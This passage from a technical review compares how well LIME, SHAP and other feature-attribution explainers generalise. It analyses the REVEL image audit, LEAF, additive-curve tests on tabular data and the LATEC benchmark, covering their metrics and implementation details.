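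In the second study, they raised the number of queries from 100 to 800 in steps of 100. Robustness rose at every step, and all the differences were significant on all four datasets. One would expect this from fitting the same number of coefficients to more data. With 64 patches, g has 65 coefficients for each class, so 100 queries are barely enough to estimate them, and the finest grid has more than 100 coefficients per class.

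Sevillano-García and colleagues found significant differences in fidelity and prescriptivity between query budgets in some of their tests, although they write that extra queries made no significant difference to either. On CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, fidelity differed significantly between 200 queries and 400, and between 200 and 800. For prescriptivity, 90 of the 112 pairwise comparisons had p-values below their threshold of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, prescriptivity differed even between 700 and 800 queries (p = 0.0002), so it may not have settled by the time the budget ran out. The p-values don't give the size or direction of these differences, which could be small. The article's text is right about concordance, which hardly changes after 200 queries.

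Based on these studies, they chose 64 patches and 800 queries for the main comparison. Their reason for choosing 64 is not very clear. They suggest that the dip in conciseness may mark the finest useful division of the picture, and that finer grids overfit, but they also say that more patches may simply work better. They did not run either study on SHAP, so the main comparison tested SHAP with settings chosen for LIME.

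### LIME against SHAP

The comparison includes seven versions of LIME, with kernel width σ from 2 to 8, and two versions of SHAP, called "global" and "local". The article doesn't define the two SHAP versions, but ReVel's documentation does. Global SHAP samples altered pictures from the whole range, from nearly complete to nearly all grey. Local SHAP, a variation that Sevillano-García and colleagues developed, uses only pictures with at least half of their patches visible.

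Local SHAP never samples a picture close to the all-grey background that Shapley values use as their starting point, so its coefficients are not generally Shapley values. Only global SHAP resembles the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, which matters for the verdict on SHAP.

LIME's local concordance falls as σ grows. Sevillano-García and colleagues describe both versions of SHAP as comparable to LIME with σ = 2, 3 or 4. The differences are small, since the chart's axis runs only from 0.94 to 1.

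LIME's local fidelity also falls as σ grows. Both versions of SHAP score lower than LIME with σ = 4, and the paper takes this to mean that SHAP gets worse farther from the instance it explains. The fidelity axis runs from 0.92 to 1.

LIME's prescriptivity scores are about the same at every width. On CIFAR-100, none of the 21 comparisons between LIME settings is significant. Global SHAP is slightly worse than LIME, and local SHAP is noticeably worse. Every difference between a SHAP version and a LIME setting is significant.

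Local SHAP is comparable to LIME in conciseness. On CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, it does not differ significantly from LIME with σ = 2. Global SHAP is less concise because it spreads importance over too many patches.

LIME becomes less robust as σ grows. The paper reports that SHAP scores best on robustness, but across all the datasets this can be true only of global SHAP. On CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, local SHAP does not differ significantly from LIME with σ = 3, which is less robust than LIME with σ = 2.

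Sevillano-García and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. For the first two metrics, the table lists the LIME widths whose scores did not differ significantly from SHAP's. Where all seven differed significantly, it gives the width with the largest p-value.

| Dataset | Concordance, global SHAP | Concordance, local SHAP | Fidelity, global SHAP | Fidelity, local SHAP |
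|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | σ = 5 | σ = 4 | σ = 7 and 8 | σ = 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | σ = 4 | None (closest: 4) | σ = 8 | σ = 8 |
| FashionMNIST | σ = 5 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 and 8 | σ = 8 |
| EMNIST | σ = 5 | σ = 5 | None (closest: 8) | None (closest: 8) |

At the explained instance, SHAP does about as well as LIME of medium width. Both versions of SHAP differ significantly from LIME with σ = 2 and σ = 3 on every dataset, and since concordance falls as σ grows, narrow LIME fits the instance better than SHAP does. An explainer that focused too much on the instance should fit it especially well, but SHAP ranks in the middle. Although this pattern is consistent, a test that finds no difference does not prove that two explainers are equal, and with 720 tests in this comparison alone, some borderline results will be due to chance.

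Without a flat g's score for comparison, it is also hard to tell whether a fidelity of 0.95 is excellent or worthless. ReVel includes an explainer with random coefficients that would have helped to settle this, but neither version of the paper reports scores for it. (The published code for it would stop with an error, because it tries to cut a list at a fractional position.)

### Was SHAP's neighbourhood too small?

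SHAP fits the instance well, but it does worse than LIME on the surrounding pictures and very badly at the change of class. Yet its explanations are stable from run to run. Sevillano-García and colleagues infer from these results together that SHAP's neighbourhood is too small, so repeated runs use almost all the same pictures.

LIME's results can test this inference, because a smaller σ gives LIME a smaller neighbourhood. Narrowing the neighbourhood raised concordance, fidelity and robustness, and barely changed prescriptivity. If SHAP's neighbourhood were even smaller, SHAP should have had the highest fidelity of all, especially since ReVel measures fidelity on the pictures with one grey patch, where an explainer fitted only to the instance's immediate surroundings would do best. Instead, SHAP's fidelity is similar to that of LIME with the widest neighbourhoods.

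The sampling rules in the article point the same way. The rule for LIME appears above. For SHAP, the chance of greying k of the 64 patches is proportional to

1 / [(k + 1)(65 − k)].

The calculation below uses the same rule for local SHAP, but with at most 32 grey patches. The percentages are calculated from these rules, not taken from the article.

| Explainer | No grey patch | 1 to 3 | 4 to 16 | 17 or more | Median number |
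|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, σ = 2 | 39% | 47% | 14% | under 0.1% | 1 |
| LIME, σ = 4 | 22% | 41% | 35% | 1% | 2 |
| LIME, σ = 8 | 12% | 28% | 49% | 12% | 5 |
| Local SHAP | 21% | 24% | 33% | 22% | 5 |
| Global SHAP | 11% | 12% | 17% | 61% | 32 |

Global SHAP has by far the widest neighbourhood, and the median picture for local SHAP has as many grey patches as the median for LIME with σ = 8. The untouched picture makes up a smaller share of either SHAP sample than of the LIME sample with σ = 2. ReVel's code draws pictures by somewhat different rules and rejects repeats. With that code, the median picture for local SHAP has about three grey patches, the same as for LIME with σ = 4. Under both sets of rules, SHAP's neighbourhood is at least as large as narrow LIME's.

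One comparison does support Sevillano-García and colleagues. Local and global SHAP share a kernel and differ mainly in whether they use heavily greyed pictures, and global SHAP has significantly better prescriptivity on all four datasets. Including pictures far from the instance apparently helps g predict what happens there. But this cannot explain why local SHAP does so much worse than LIME, because LIME with σ = 2 almost never uses a picture with more than 16 grey patches and still has far better prescriptivity.

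The diagnosis also becomes more plausible if one counts weights instead of pictures. SHAP's kernel gives a picture with one grey patch 62 times the weight of a picture with two. Pictures drawn in proportion to these weights should count equally in the regression, because the drawing has already taken the weights into account, but ReVel applies the kernel again there. The code rejects repeats, so each of the 64 pictures with one grey patch can appear only once among the 800. Yet for local SHAP, these 64 pictures carry about 94% of the total weight (again by arithmetic), and almost every run includes all of them. In this sense, SHAP does have a tiny neighbourhood and reuse the same pictures.

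Fidelity then becomes even harder to explain. The package measures fidelity on exactly these 64 pictures, and g has 65 adjustable numbers for each class. An ordinary regression that gave these pictures nearly all the weight would fit them almost perfectly and get a fidelity close to 1. Something else must be keeping g from fitting them.

### A possible cause in the regression

ReVel fits g by ridge regression and leaves the penalty on large coefficients at the software's default strength of 1. This penalty affects the fit less when the weights have a larger sum. LIME's 800 weights add up to more than 800 in the package's code, so the penalty makes almost no difference. SHAP's weights add up to about 1, so the penalty dominates the fit.

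The effect is easy to work out if one fits g to the 64 pictures with one grey patch and ignores the small weight on the rest. Let dᵢ be the drop in a class's logit when patch i goes grey, and d̄ the average drop over all 64 patches. The coefficient of patch i is then

aᵢ = (dᵢ − d̄) / 65.

If removing a patch lowers the "dog" logit by 6.5 more than average, which is enough to change most predictions, the patch gets a coefficient of 0.1. The explanation g returns nearly the same output whichever patches are grey.

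A flat g would produce most of what the audit found for local SHAP. Concordance is good because g's output is close to the average over the pictures with one grey patch, which is usually close to f(x). Fidelity is lower than narrow LIME's because g misses the few patches that matter. Prescriptivity is poor because g never changes class, and the package then scores it on the all-grey picture. Conciseness is normal because this metric divides every importance by the largest, which mostly cancels out the shrinkage. This leaves the relative effect of greying single patches, which is roughly what narrow LIME measures too. That would explain why local SHAP and LIME with σ = 2 are equally concise on two of the datasets.

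Global SHAP should behave differently because its sample includes pictures with only two visible patches. These are so far from the rest that they determine the overall slope of g despite their small weights. The penalty therefore leaves most of this slope in place, and g can still change class. But the penalty also flattens the differences between patches, so all 64 get nearly equal coefficients. Such an explanation has low conciseness and hardly varies between runs, which again matches the audit. Near the instance, both versions of g are close to the same constant, and the tests found no significant difference between local and global SHAP in concordance or fidelity on any dataset.

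This is a calculation from the published code, not a rerun of the experiment. The code may have changed since 2022, and the article gives no value for the penalty, though it does describe solving SHAP by ridge regression, as with LIME. If the experiments used this regression, REVEL's metrics exposed a real defect. But the defect would be in the weights and penalty of one implementation, so it would be no reason to expect the same from SHAP software that solves the regression without a penalty.

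### Telling the causes apart

Correcting the regression might not raise SHAP's score to LIME's. As the three-patch example showed, exact Shapley values also score below a purely local fit on pictures with one grey patch when several patches are redundant. The loss of fidelity would usually be small with 64 patches, since each receives on average only a 64th of the total credit, but the differences in the audit are also small.

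The grey patches may also be part of the cause. The networks learned from complete pictures, so there is no reason to expect sensible output for a picture that is mostly grey squares. Sevillano-García and colleagues similarly say that an almost entirely grey image gives little information, and they expect global SHAP's use of nearly empty inputs to suit tabular data better. The problem affects global SHAP most, since about 60% of its altered pictures have lost more than a quarter of their patches. It also affects prescriptivity for every explainer, especially those that must remove many patches before g changes class.

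The audit cannot separate these causes because it measures agreement at too few distances. Fidelity covers only pictures with one grey patch, and the picture used for prescriptivity depends on the explainer. An auditor could test all the explainers on the same pictures with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey patches and plot the error against the number of patches, since each possible cause would produce a different curve. Three of the causes also have a direct remedy, and applying it should narrow the gap between SHAP and LIME if that cause is responsible. Redundancy has no direct remedy because it also lowers the fidelity of exact Shapley values.

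| Possible cause | Where SHAP's errors should appear | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood too small | Close to zero with one grey patch, then growing | Fit SHAP and LIME to the same altered pictures |
| Ridge penalty too strong | Already with one grey patch, in proportion to that patch's effect | Set the penalty close to zero |
| Redundant patches | With few grey patches, even for exact Shapley values, and none for the all-grey picture | None: compare SHAP with the best linear g for each distance |
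| Grey pictures unlike the training data | Mostly in heavily greyed pictures | Train the network on partly greyed pictures as well |

A coarser grid would allow a test of redundancy without sampling error. A 4 by 4 grid of patches gives 65,536 possible pictures, so one can run the network on all of them and compute the Shapley values exactly. At the 15 to 20 queries per second recorded in the package's worked example, this takes about an hour for each explained picture, or less if the network processes pictures in batches. Changing the penalty is much easier, since it requires only changing one argument in the code and repeating the comparison on a few hundred pictures. If local SHAP's prescriptivity then rose to LIME's level, over-focus would no longer be needed to explain the result.

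## Does LIME generalise better than SHAP on tabular data?

The image audit concluded that LIME generalises better than SHAP. On tabular data, the answer depends on whether a single explanation or a collection of them has to generalise. There is weak evidence that a single LIME explanation is more likely to still hold after the row it explains is changed. But SHAP is clearly better when a collection of explanations is used to predict how the black box treats rows that have not been explained.

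### One explanation at a time

The evidence on single explanations comes from LEAF. Amparore and colleagues used four datasets, covering drug consumption (10 features), heart risk (15), breast cancer (30) and arrhythmia (279). On each, they trained six classifiers, ranging from a linear model to a neural network, and explained 100 rows 50 times each with LIME and kernel SHAP. They give exact scores for both explainers on only one row and present the other results as charts.

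That row describes a person to whom a random forest assigns a 0.72 probability of being a frequent caffeine user. With four features in each explanation, LIME scored 0.78 for local concordance and SHAP 0.949, but for local fidelity LIME scored 0.762 and SHAP 0.375. SHAP picked the same four features in all 50 runs, while LIME's selection varied. SHAP also had the better prescriptivity, so its g was the better guide to where the forest's predicted class changes, even though its concordance and fidelity scores look like over-focus.

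The way LEAF turns SHAP attributions into a linear function may explain this. An attribution is an amount, but the coefficients of g are slopes, so LEAF divides each attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose the black box is f(x) = x², and its single feature x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 1 and the prediction at x = 2 is 4, so SHAP's attribution is 3 and the slope is 3/2. LIME with a very narrow kernel finds the slope of the curve at x = 2, which is 4.

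| Input z | f(z) | g(z), SHAP | g(z), narrow LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the explained instance) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0 (the average) | 0 | 1 | −4 |

SHAP's g runs from the average prediction to the prediction being explained. It is less accurate than LIME's g close to x, but between x and the average its error never exceeds about 1.6, while LIME's grows to 4. If the class boundary lies between the explained person and the average person, as it often will, SHAP's g may well be more reliable for locating the boundary.

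The division can also produce extreme slopes. A random forest's output jumps at thresholds, so a feature can have an attribution of 0.05 even if its value is only a tenth of a standard deviation from the average, which gives a slope of 0.5 per standard deviation. LEAF tests fidelity on copies that typically differ from the row by about a standard deviation in every feature. On such a copy, the change in this feature alone could lower g from 0.72 to 0.22. Amparore and colleagues don't report the slopes, so we don't know whether this happened to the caffeine row.

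Their charts for the drug data show that fidelity depends at least as much on the black box as on the explainer. Fidelity was high for the linear and logistic models and, with LIME only, for the random forest. It was very poor with both explainers for the neural network and the support vector machine, the two most accurate classifiers on that dataset (90% and 93%, against 58% for the linear model and 59% for the logistic one). So neither explainer generalised well on the models people would most want explained. Prescriptivity followed a similar pattern. SHAP achieved good scores with fewer features than LIME, but mainly on the linear and logistic models.

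In one of their examples, a neural network gives a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. LEAF uses a three-feature SHAP explanation to change her record until g reaches 0.5, partly by lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. The network scores the new record at about 0.49, so prescriptivity is about 0.98. Amparore and colleagues chose this case because its prescriptivity was high, and they warn that the score describes the classifier and doesn't mean the changes would cure the patient.

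SHAP's explanations were perfectly repeatable with 10 features, but on the three larger datasets they varied between runs and their concordance was worse. Ten features form 1,024 possible sets, and the software can try them all. Its default budget is 2,048 sets plus twice the number of features, which covers every set for up to 11 features. The heart-risk data have 32,768 sets and the breast-cancer data more than a billion, so SHAP has to sample. Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general.

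### From attributions to a predictor

A more recent test uses many explanations together. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) argue that if explanations describe how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from them. They apply this test to SHAP.

1. Explain a sample of training rows. For each feature, pair its value in each row with its attribution in that row.
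2. Sort the pairs into 20 bins by feature value, with about equally many rows in each, and average the attributions in each bin.
3. Join the averages with straight lines to make a curve, and shift the curve so that its average over the rows is zero.
4. For a row that played no part in the explanations, read each feature's curve at that row's value. Add the readings together, and add the average prediction.
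5. Compare the totals with the black box's predictions on all such rows.

The score is R² = 1 − Σ(f − p)² / Σ(f − f̄)², where f is the black box's prediction, f̄ is its average prediction and p is the rebuilt prediction. It is 1 if the curves reproduce the black box exactly, 0 if they do only as well as its average prediction, and negative if they do worse. The procedure fits only the constant to the data. If Selbæk and Hammer had fed the readings into a flexible learner, it could have recovered patterns that were never in the explanations.

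LIME's coefficients are slopes, so Selbæk and Hammer convert them to contributions by multiplying each slope by the distance between the feature's value and its average. This is the reverse of what LEAF does to SHAP. On the squaring model, SHAP's attribution at any x is x² − 1, so its curve is the black box shifted to average zero, and R² is 1. LIME's slope at x is 2x, so its contribution is 2x · x = 2x², twice what it should be, and R² is 0. Halving the curve raises R² to 1, so LIME's slopes contained everything needed to rebuild the model and only the curve's scale was wrong.

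Two other methods produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets a feature to the same value in every row of the data, averages the black box's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Some altered rows may be impossible, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these by splitting the feature's range into narrow intervals and using only the rows that already lie in each one. ALE averages how much the prediction changes for those rows when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other, then adds up the averages across intervals.

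A shortcut would be to skip the curves and predict a new row by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby explained rows, giving closer rows more weight. Selbæk and Hammer show that this tests nothing. SHAP's attributions for row i always add up to f(xᵢ) − f̄, so with weights wᵢ that sum to 1, the prediction is

f̄ + Σ wᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − f̄) = Σ wᵢ · f(xᵢ).

The individual attributions cancel out, leaving a weighted average of the black box's predictions for nearby rows. If a row's total is 2, the result is the same whether its attributions are 3 and −1 or 100 and −98. The method also scores perfectly on rows it has already explained, so a lower score on new rows can look like a failure of SHAP to generalise.

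The same idea does work as a test for LIME, because each explanation is a function that one can evaluate at the new row. Selbæk and Hammer averaged the outputs of LIME's local functions in this way and obtained an R² of 0.463.

### SHAP's lead and LIME's scale

The study covers 13 real datasets, with 270 to 8,192 rows each, and 9 synthetic designs. Selbæk and Hammer trained four kinds of black-box model (random forest, gradient boosting, neural network and support vector machine) on 20 random splits of each. The table gives the average R² on the real datasets, first with the curves added unweighted and then with each curve weighted by regression.

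| Source of the curves | Added as they are | With refitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Average predictions, no explanation | Not tested | 0.781 |

When the curves are simply added, SHAP leads LIME by 0.258, and its leads over PDP and ALE are also statistically significant. PDP and ALE differ by only 0.011, too little to tell them apart. The tests rightly treat each dataset as a single observation, since splits of the same data are not independent.

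Refitting closes most of these gaps. SHAP's lead over PDP falls from 0.096 to 0.018. LIME gains 0.222, so much of its loss comes from curves with the wrong scale. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the wrong scale to the penalty in LIME's regression, which shrinks the coefficients. The squaring example shows that converting slopes into contributions can also distort the scale, even if the slopes are exact.

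The last row of the table is a control. SHAP and LIME go through the binning step and PDP and ALE don't, so the binning itself might have helped SHAP. To check, Selbæk and Hammer binned the black box's own predictions against each feature, without any attributions. LIME's refitted score of 0.762 is below the control's 0.781, so on average LIME's curves reproduced the black box slightly less well than curves made without an explainer. Selbæk and Hammer write that the control scores below every explanation method, but their comparison leaves LIME out.

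The same curves can predict the true outcome instead of the black box's output. The score is then the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of the four | 0.917 |
| Sum of curves fitted directly to the outcome | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| PDP curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
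| ALE curves | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

LIME is last again. This time a uniform scale error can't explain the result, because halving every curve wouldn't change the ranking of cases. Some of LIME's curves must be wrong relative to the others, or have the wrong shape. A plain linear model, which needs neither a black box nor an explainer, does better than both LIME and ALE.

Selbæk and Hammer also found that LIME's software stores the coefficients for regression models twice, once with the signs reversed, and that the reversed set is in the more obvious place. They read this set during development, which reversed the signs in every local explanation and made the rebuilt predictions less accurate than always predicting the average.

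*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) also supports SHAP's lead, using a different method. Carmichael and Scheirer built models as sums of known effects, so that they could compare each explainer's attributions with the true contributions. SHAP did better than LIME, PDP and two other explainers, though all five began to fail as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer reject slopes as the correct answer because a feature can have a negative slope and a positive contribution, as in the squaring model at x = −2. This is reasonable, but it means the comparison uses SHAP's idea of importance rather than LIME's.

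### The additive ceiling

A sum of curves can't reproduce an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. This limits the score of any explainer in the test. Take the black box

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,

where both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of each other. Each of the three terms contributes a variance of 1. The best sum of curves is x₁ + x₂, which leaves out the product, so no additive explanation can score above 2/3. Selbæk and Hammer use this share of the variance as a reference. An explainer that scores 0.65 on this model is doing almost as well as possible, whereas the same score on a model without interactions would be poor.

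They also prove that when the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves always reaches the ceiling. The interaction terms average to zero over the other features at every value of any one feature, so they are uncorrelated with every possible single-feature curve. No change to the PDP curves could therefore capture any part of them.

SHAP therefore has no advantage over PDP here. In the example, SHAP splits the product equally, so x₁ receives x₁ + x₁x₂/2. Among rows with the same x₁, x₂ averages zero, so the binning step reduces the attribution to x₁, which is the PDP curve. In the experiments on the five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 below PDP on average and didn't win on any of them.

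If the two features have a correlation of 0.5, rows with a high x₁ tend to have a high x₂ as well, so the product averages 0.5x₁² at a given x₁. Half of this goes into SHAP's curve for x₁, which makes it bend, and the same happens for x₂. The PDP curves stay straight because PDP ignores the correlation. The calculated scores are now 0.71 for the PDP curves, 0.87 for the SHAP curves and 0.89 for the best possible sum of curves.

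Because PDP is no longer optimal, other explainers can score above it, and 48% of their scores on the real datasets did. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 datasets, and Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends entirely on whether features are correlated. The example shows that correlation can have this effect, but their conclusion relies on comparing the real datasets with the five synthetic designs, which differ in many other ways. They also built three synthetic designs with increasing correlation, which would isolate the cause, but they used them to study PDP's refitted weights and don't report SHAP's lead over PDP on them.

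They also say that SHAP's advantage comes from the attributions, not the binning, because the control scored lower than SHAP. I don't think the control can establish this. In the example, the attributions are equally exact with and without correlation, and SHAP gains on PDP only because the bins average over real rows, in which x₁ and x₂ move together. One could test this on real data by shuffling each column separately, explaining the shuffled rows and building the curves from those explanations. In the example, this would eliminate SHAP's lead.

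Refitted weights give a rough warning of correlated features. With independent features, Selbæk and Hammer found that refitting PDP's curves changed R² by at most 0.4% for three of the four kinds of black box and slightly lowered it for random forests. At a correlation of 0.85, refitting raised R² by 4% for random forests and 59% for neural networks. They suggest that neural networks give wild predictions for the impossible rows that PDP creates, while a forest's predictions stay within the range it has learned. They estimate that leaving the weights alone lowers R² by 1–2% for typical tabular data. This doesn't fit their own results on the 13 real datasets, where refitting raised PDP's R² from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of 15%.

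The averages exclude one further dataset because PDP failed so badly on its support vector machine that this single case would have dominated them. Including it would presumably have widened SHAP's lead over PDP.

### Scores that follow from the method

Some results that favour SHAP on tabular data were certain in advance. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared explainers on four healthcare datasets, using a random forest as the black box for both LIME and SHAP. Its "fidelity" metric is local concordance, the agreement between f and g at the explained instance. TreeSHAP, which computes exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees, scored 1.000 on every dataset, while LIME scored between 0.791 and 0.890.

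TreeSHAP's attributions add up to the prediction by definition, so a score of 1.000 can confirm only that the software works. Qureshi and colleagues point this out and say that the score is not evidence of SHAP's superiority. The score doesn't measure generalisation either, because the metric uses only the explained instance. The comparison is also uneven because LIME's explanations contained at most ten features, while the SHAP total included every feature.

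LIME's scores are more informative than SHAP's because the method doesn't guarantee them. On the diabetic retinopathy data, LIME's surrogate model g predicted the same class as the forest for only 54% of the patients, although its average error in probability was 0.168. Many of the forest's probabilities were presumably close to 0.5, where a small error can change the class.

A similar guarantee appears in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026), which compares LIME and kernel SHAP with feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and takes the change in the prediction as the attribution. One of the paper's metrics, Faithfulness Estimate, also replaces features with a baseline and correlates the changes in the prediction with the attributions. On rows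 that all the models classified correctly, feature ablation's average score on this metric was between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on how accurate the models were. Pereira and colleagues note that feature ablation and the metric carry out nearly the same operation, so a high score was to be expected.

Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.28 and 0.57 on the same rows, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28. Pereira and colleagues conclude that LIME is unreliable "with the tested kernel parameters". This qualification matters because they set the kernel width to 0.1, while the default in LIME's software is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or about 2.4 for ten features. If the altered copies differ from the row by about one standard deviation in each of ten features, the default gives a typical copy a weight of 0.17. A width of 0.1 gives it about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which a computer rounds to zero.

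In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data and found that all of LIME's coefficients were zero at a kernel width of 0.1. Nearly all the weight was on the explained instance itself, and a slope can't be estimated from a single point. They propose drawing the copies closer to the instance instead of drawing them widely and then giving the distant ones less weight. Even this fails for a forest if the copies are too close, because its output is flat between thresholds. It is uncertain whether LIME's coefficients also fell to zero in the benchmark, since Pereira and colleagues used different software and don't state how far their copies lay from the original. Repeating the runs with the default width would settle this.

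The two studies also have conflicting results on robustness, which both define as stability under small changes to the input. In the healthcare comparison, noise changed LIME's explanations by 0.042 to 0.067 on average and SHAP's by at most 0.013. In the benchmark, LIME was the most robust explainer, with average changes of 0.12 to 0.45, and kernel SHAP was the least, with 0.99 to 1.40. Much of this difference is probably due to the version of SHAP used. The healthcare comparison used TreeSHAP, which has no random component. The benchmark's kernel SHAP estimated its attributions from 200 samples on datasets with an average of 93 features, so its explanations would vary even without any change to the input. The healthcare test was also easy for TreeSHAP because many of the medical fields are whole-number codes, and adding noise of about 0.01 to a code of 0 or 1 rarely moves it across a threshold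 in a forest.

### Which results contradict the image audit?

Once one separates the results by where each test applies the explanation, most of the apparent conflict disappears.

| Test | Where it applies the explanation | Better explainer |
|---|---|---|
| REVEL concordance, images | The explained picture | Narrow LIME |
| LEAF concordance, drug data | The explained row, with only some features kept | SHAP, except on linear and logistic models |
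| REVEL fidelity, images | Copies with one grey patch | LIME, unless its kernel is wide |
| LEAF fidelity, caffeine row | Copies about a standard deviation away in each feature | LIME |
| REVEL prescriptivity, images | The picture at which g changes class | LIME |
| LEAF prescriptivity, caffeine row | The nearest point at which g equals one half | SHAP |
| Added curves, 13 datasets | New rows, with many explanations combined | SHAP |

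The image and tabular results agree on local fidelity, although REVEL's copies are much closer to the original than LEAF's. However, the tabular evidence is limited to one row of exact scores and some charts, all based on a metric that may favour LIME.

The added curves use each attribution only at the feature value where SHAP computed it, so they don't test whether one row's g holds for another row. An explainer can therefore over-focus badly and still score well on them. On the squaring model, SHAP's curve is perfect even though its g is already off by 1 at z = 1.5, four times LIME's error. SHAP's 0.798 is thus compatible with the claim that its individual explanations fail away from the instance. But it is evidence against a broader reading of the image audit, that SHAP's attributions are of little use beyond the cases they explain.

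The real contradictions are in concordance and prescriptivity, where SHAP did worse than narrow LIME on images but mostly better than LIME in LEAF. The data, exact definitions and implementations all differ. For the ten features of the drug data, the SHAP software could compute exact Shapley values, while the published REVEL code fits SHAP with a penalty that may flatten g. If the image experiments used that penalty, it could explain both reversals.

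No one has yet directly compared how far from the explained row LIME's and SHAP's explanations stay accurate on tabular data. The comparison would be easy to run, because LEAF converts SHAP's attributions into a function g that, like LIME's, can be evaluated on any row. An auditor could apply each row's g to other real rows at increasing distances and plot the error for both explainers. The plot would also need the error from reusing f(x), the black box's prediction for the explained row, because an explanation that can't beat this baseline is no help in predicting the black box's output on nearby rows.

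## What do audits of many explainers at once find?

LIME and kernel SHAP only query the black box. Many other explainers use its internals, most often a neural network's gradients, which give the change in the output for a tiny change in each part of the input. Audits have compared as many as 17 explainers at once, and no explainer has scored best on every property. The most faithful explainer depends on the kind of data. Audits find poor robustness more consistently, especially in explainers that estimate attributions from random samples.

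Several of these audits include the explainers below.

| Explainer | How it computes attributions |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covers one region at a time and records how far the output falls |
| Integrated Gradients | Moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up the gradients on the way |
| Expected Gradients (also called GradientSHAP) | Does the same from many starting points drawn from real data, and averages the results |
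| DeepLIFT | Compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input and passes the differences back to the input |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | Averages DeepLIFT over many starting points |
| LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) | Divides the output among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, down to the input |
| Raw attention | Reads off the weights with which a transformer network combines the parts of its input |

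### Toolkits for running a suite

Two software packages made such comparisons practical. Quantus takes a trained model, a batch of inputs with their labels, and the attributions to test, and returns a score for each input on each chosen metric. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explainability in models that combine several kinds of data, lists the six groups of metrics in Quantus: faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localization (whether the explanation falls on the object a person marked), randomization (whether scrambling the model changes the explanation), and axiomatic metrics (whether the explanation follows rules such as attributions adding up to the prediction).

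*OpenXAI* (2022) bundles datasets, explainers and metrics with public leaderboards, so a developer can add a new explainer and see how it ranks. Its fixed datasets make results comparable between research groups, whereas Quantus users choose their own data and models.

Both packages still require judgement. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that the metrics' creators have not verified its implementations, and that some papers did not fully define their metrics. The guidelines also list settings that often change the results considerably. One is whether to count the sign of an attribution. A feature with an attribution of −0.9 may rank last in importance if signs count and first if they don't, and many faithfulness metrics remove features in order of importance.

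### LATEC

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) evaluated 17 explainers with 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. It covers two-dimensional images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as points in space. For each kind of data, they used three datasets and three networks, including one transformer. Because not every explainer works on every network, there are 7,560 combinations of explainer, metric, dataset and network. The 378,000 published scores work out to 50 per combination.

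Raw scores on different metrics have no common scale, so Klein and colleagues convert them to ranks.

1. For each metric, dataset and network, take the median of an explainer's standardised scores over the explained inputs.
2. Average these medians over all the datasets and networks for one kind of data.
3. Rank the explainers on each metric.
4. For each property, report the mean, the median and the standard deviation of an explainer's ranks.

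The standard deviation shows how much results differ across the metrics for one property. The table gives mean ranks on images for eight of the 17 explainers, where 1 is best. The faithfulness figures are calculated from the published ranks.

| Explainer | Faithfulness (11 metrics) | Robustness (6) | Complexity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.7 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
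| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.7 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 |

Expected Gradients ranks first on robustness and near the top on faithfulness, but last on all three complexity metrics. LRP shows the opposite pattern. It concentrates importance on very few pixels, and Klein and colleagues think it leaves out pixels that matter. Kernel SHAP does badly on robustness, faithfulness and complexity, while the related methods DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients do well on faithfulness. Results for one SHAP implementation therefore don't carry over to the others, and the REVEL comparison on images tested only Kernel SHAP.

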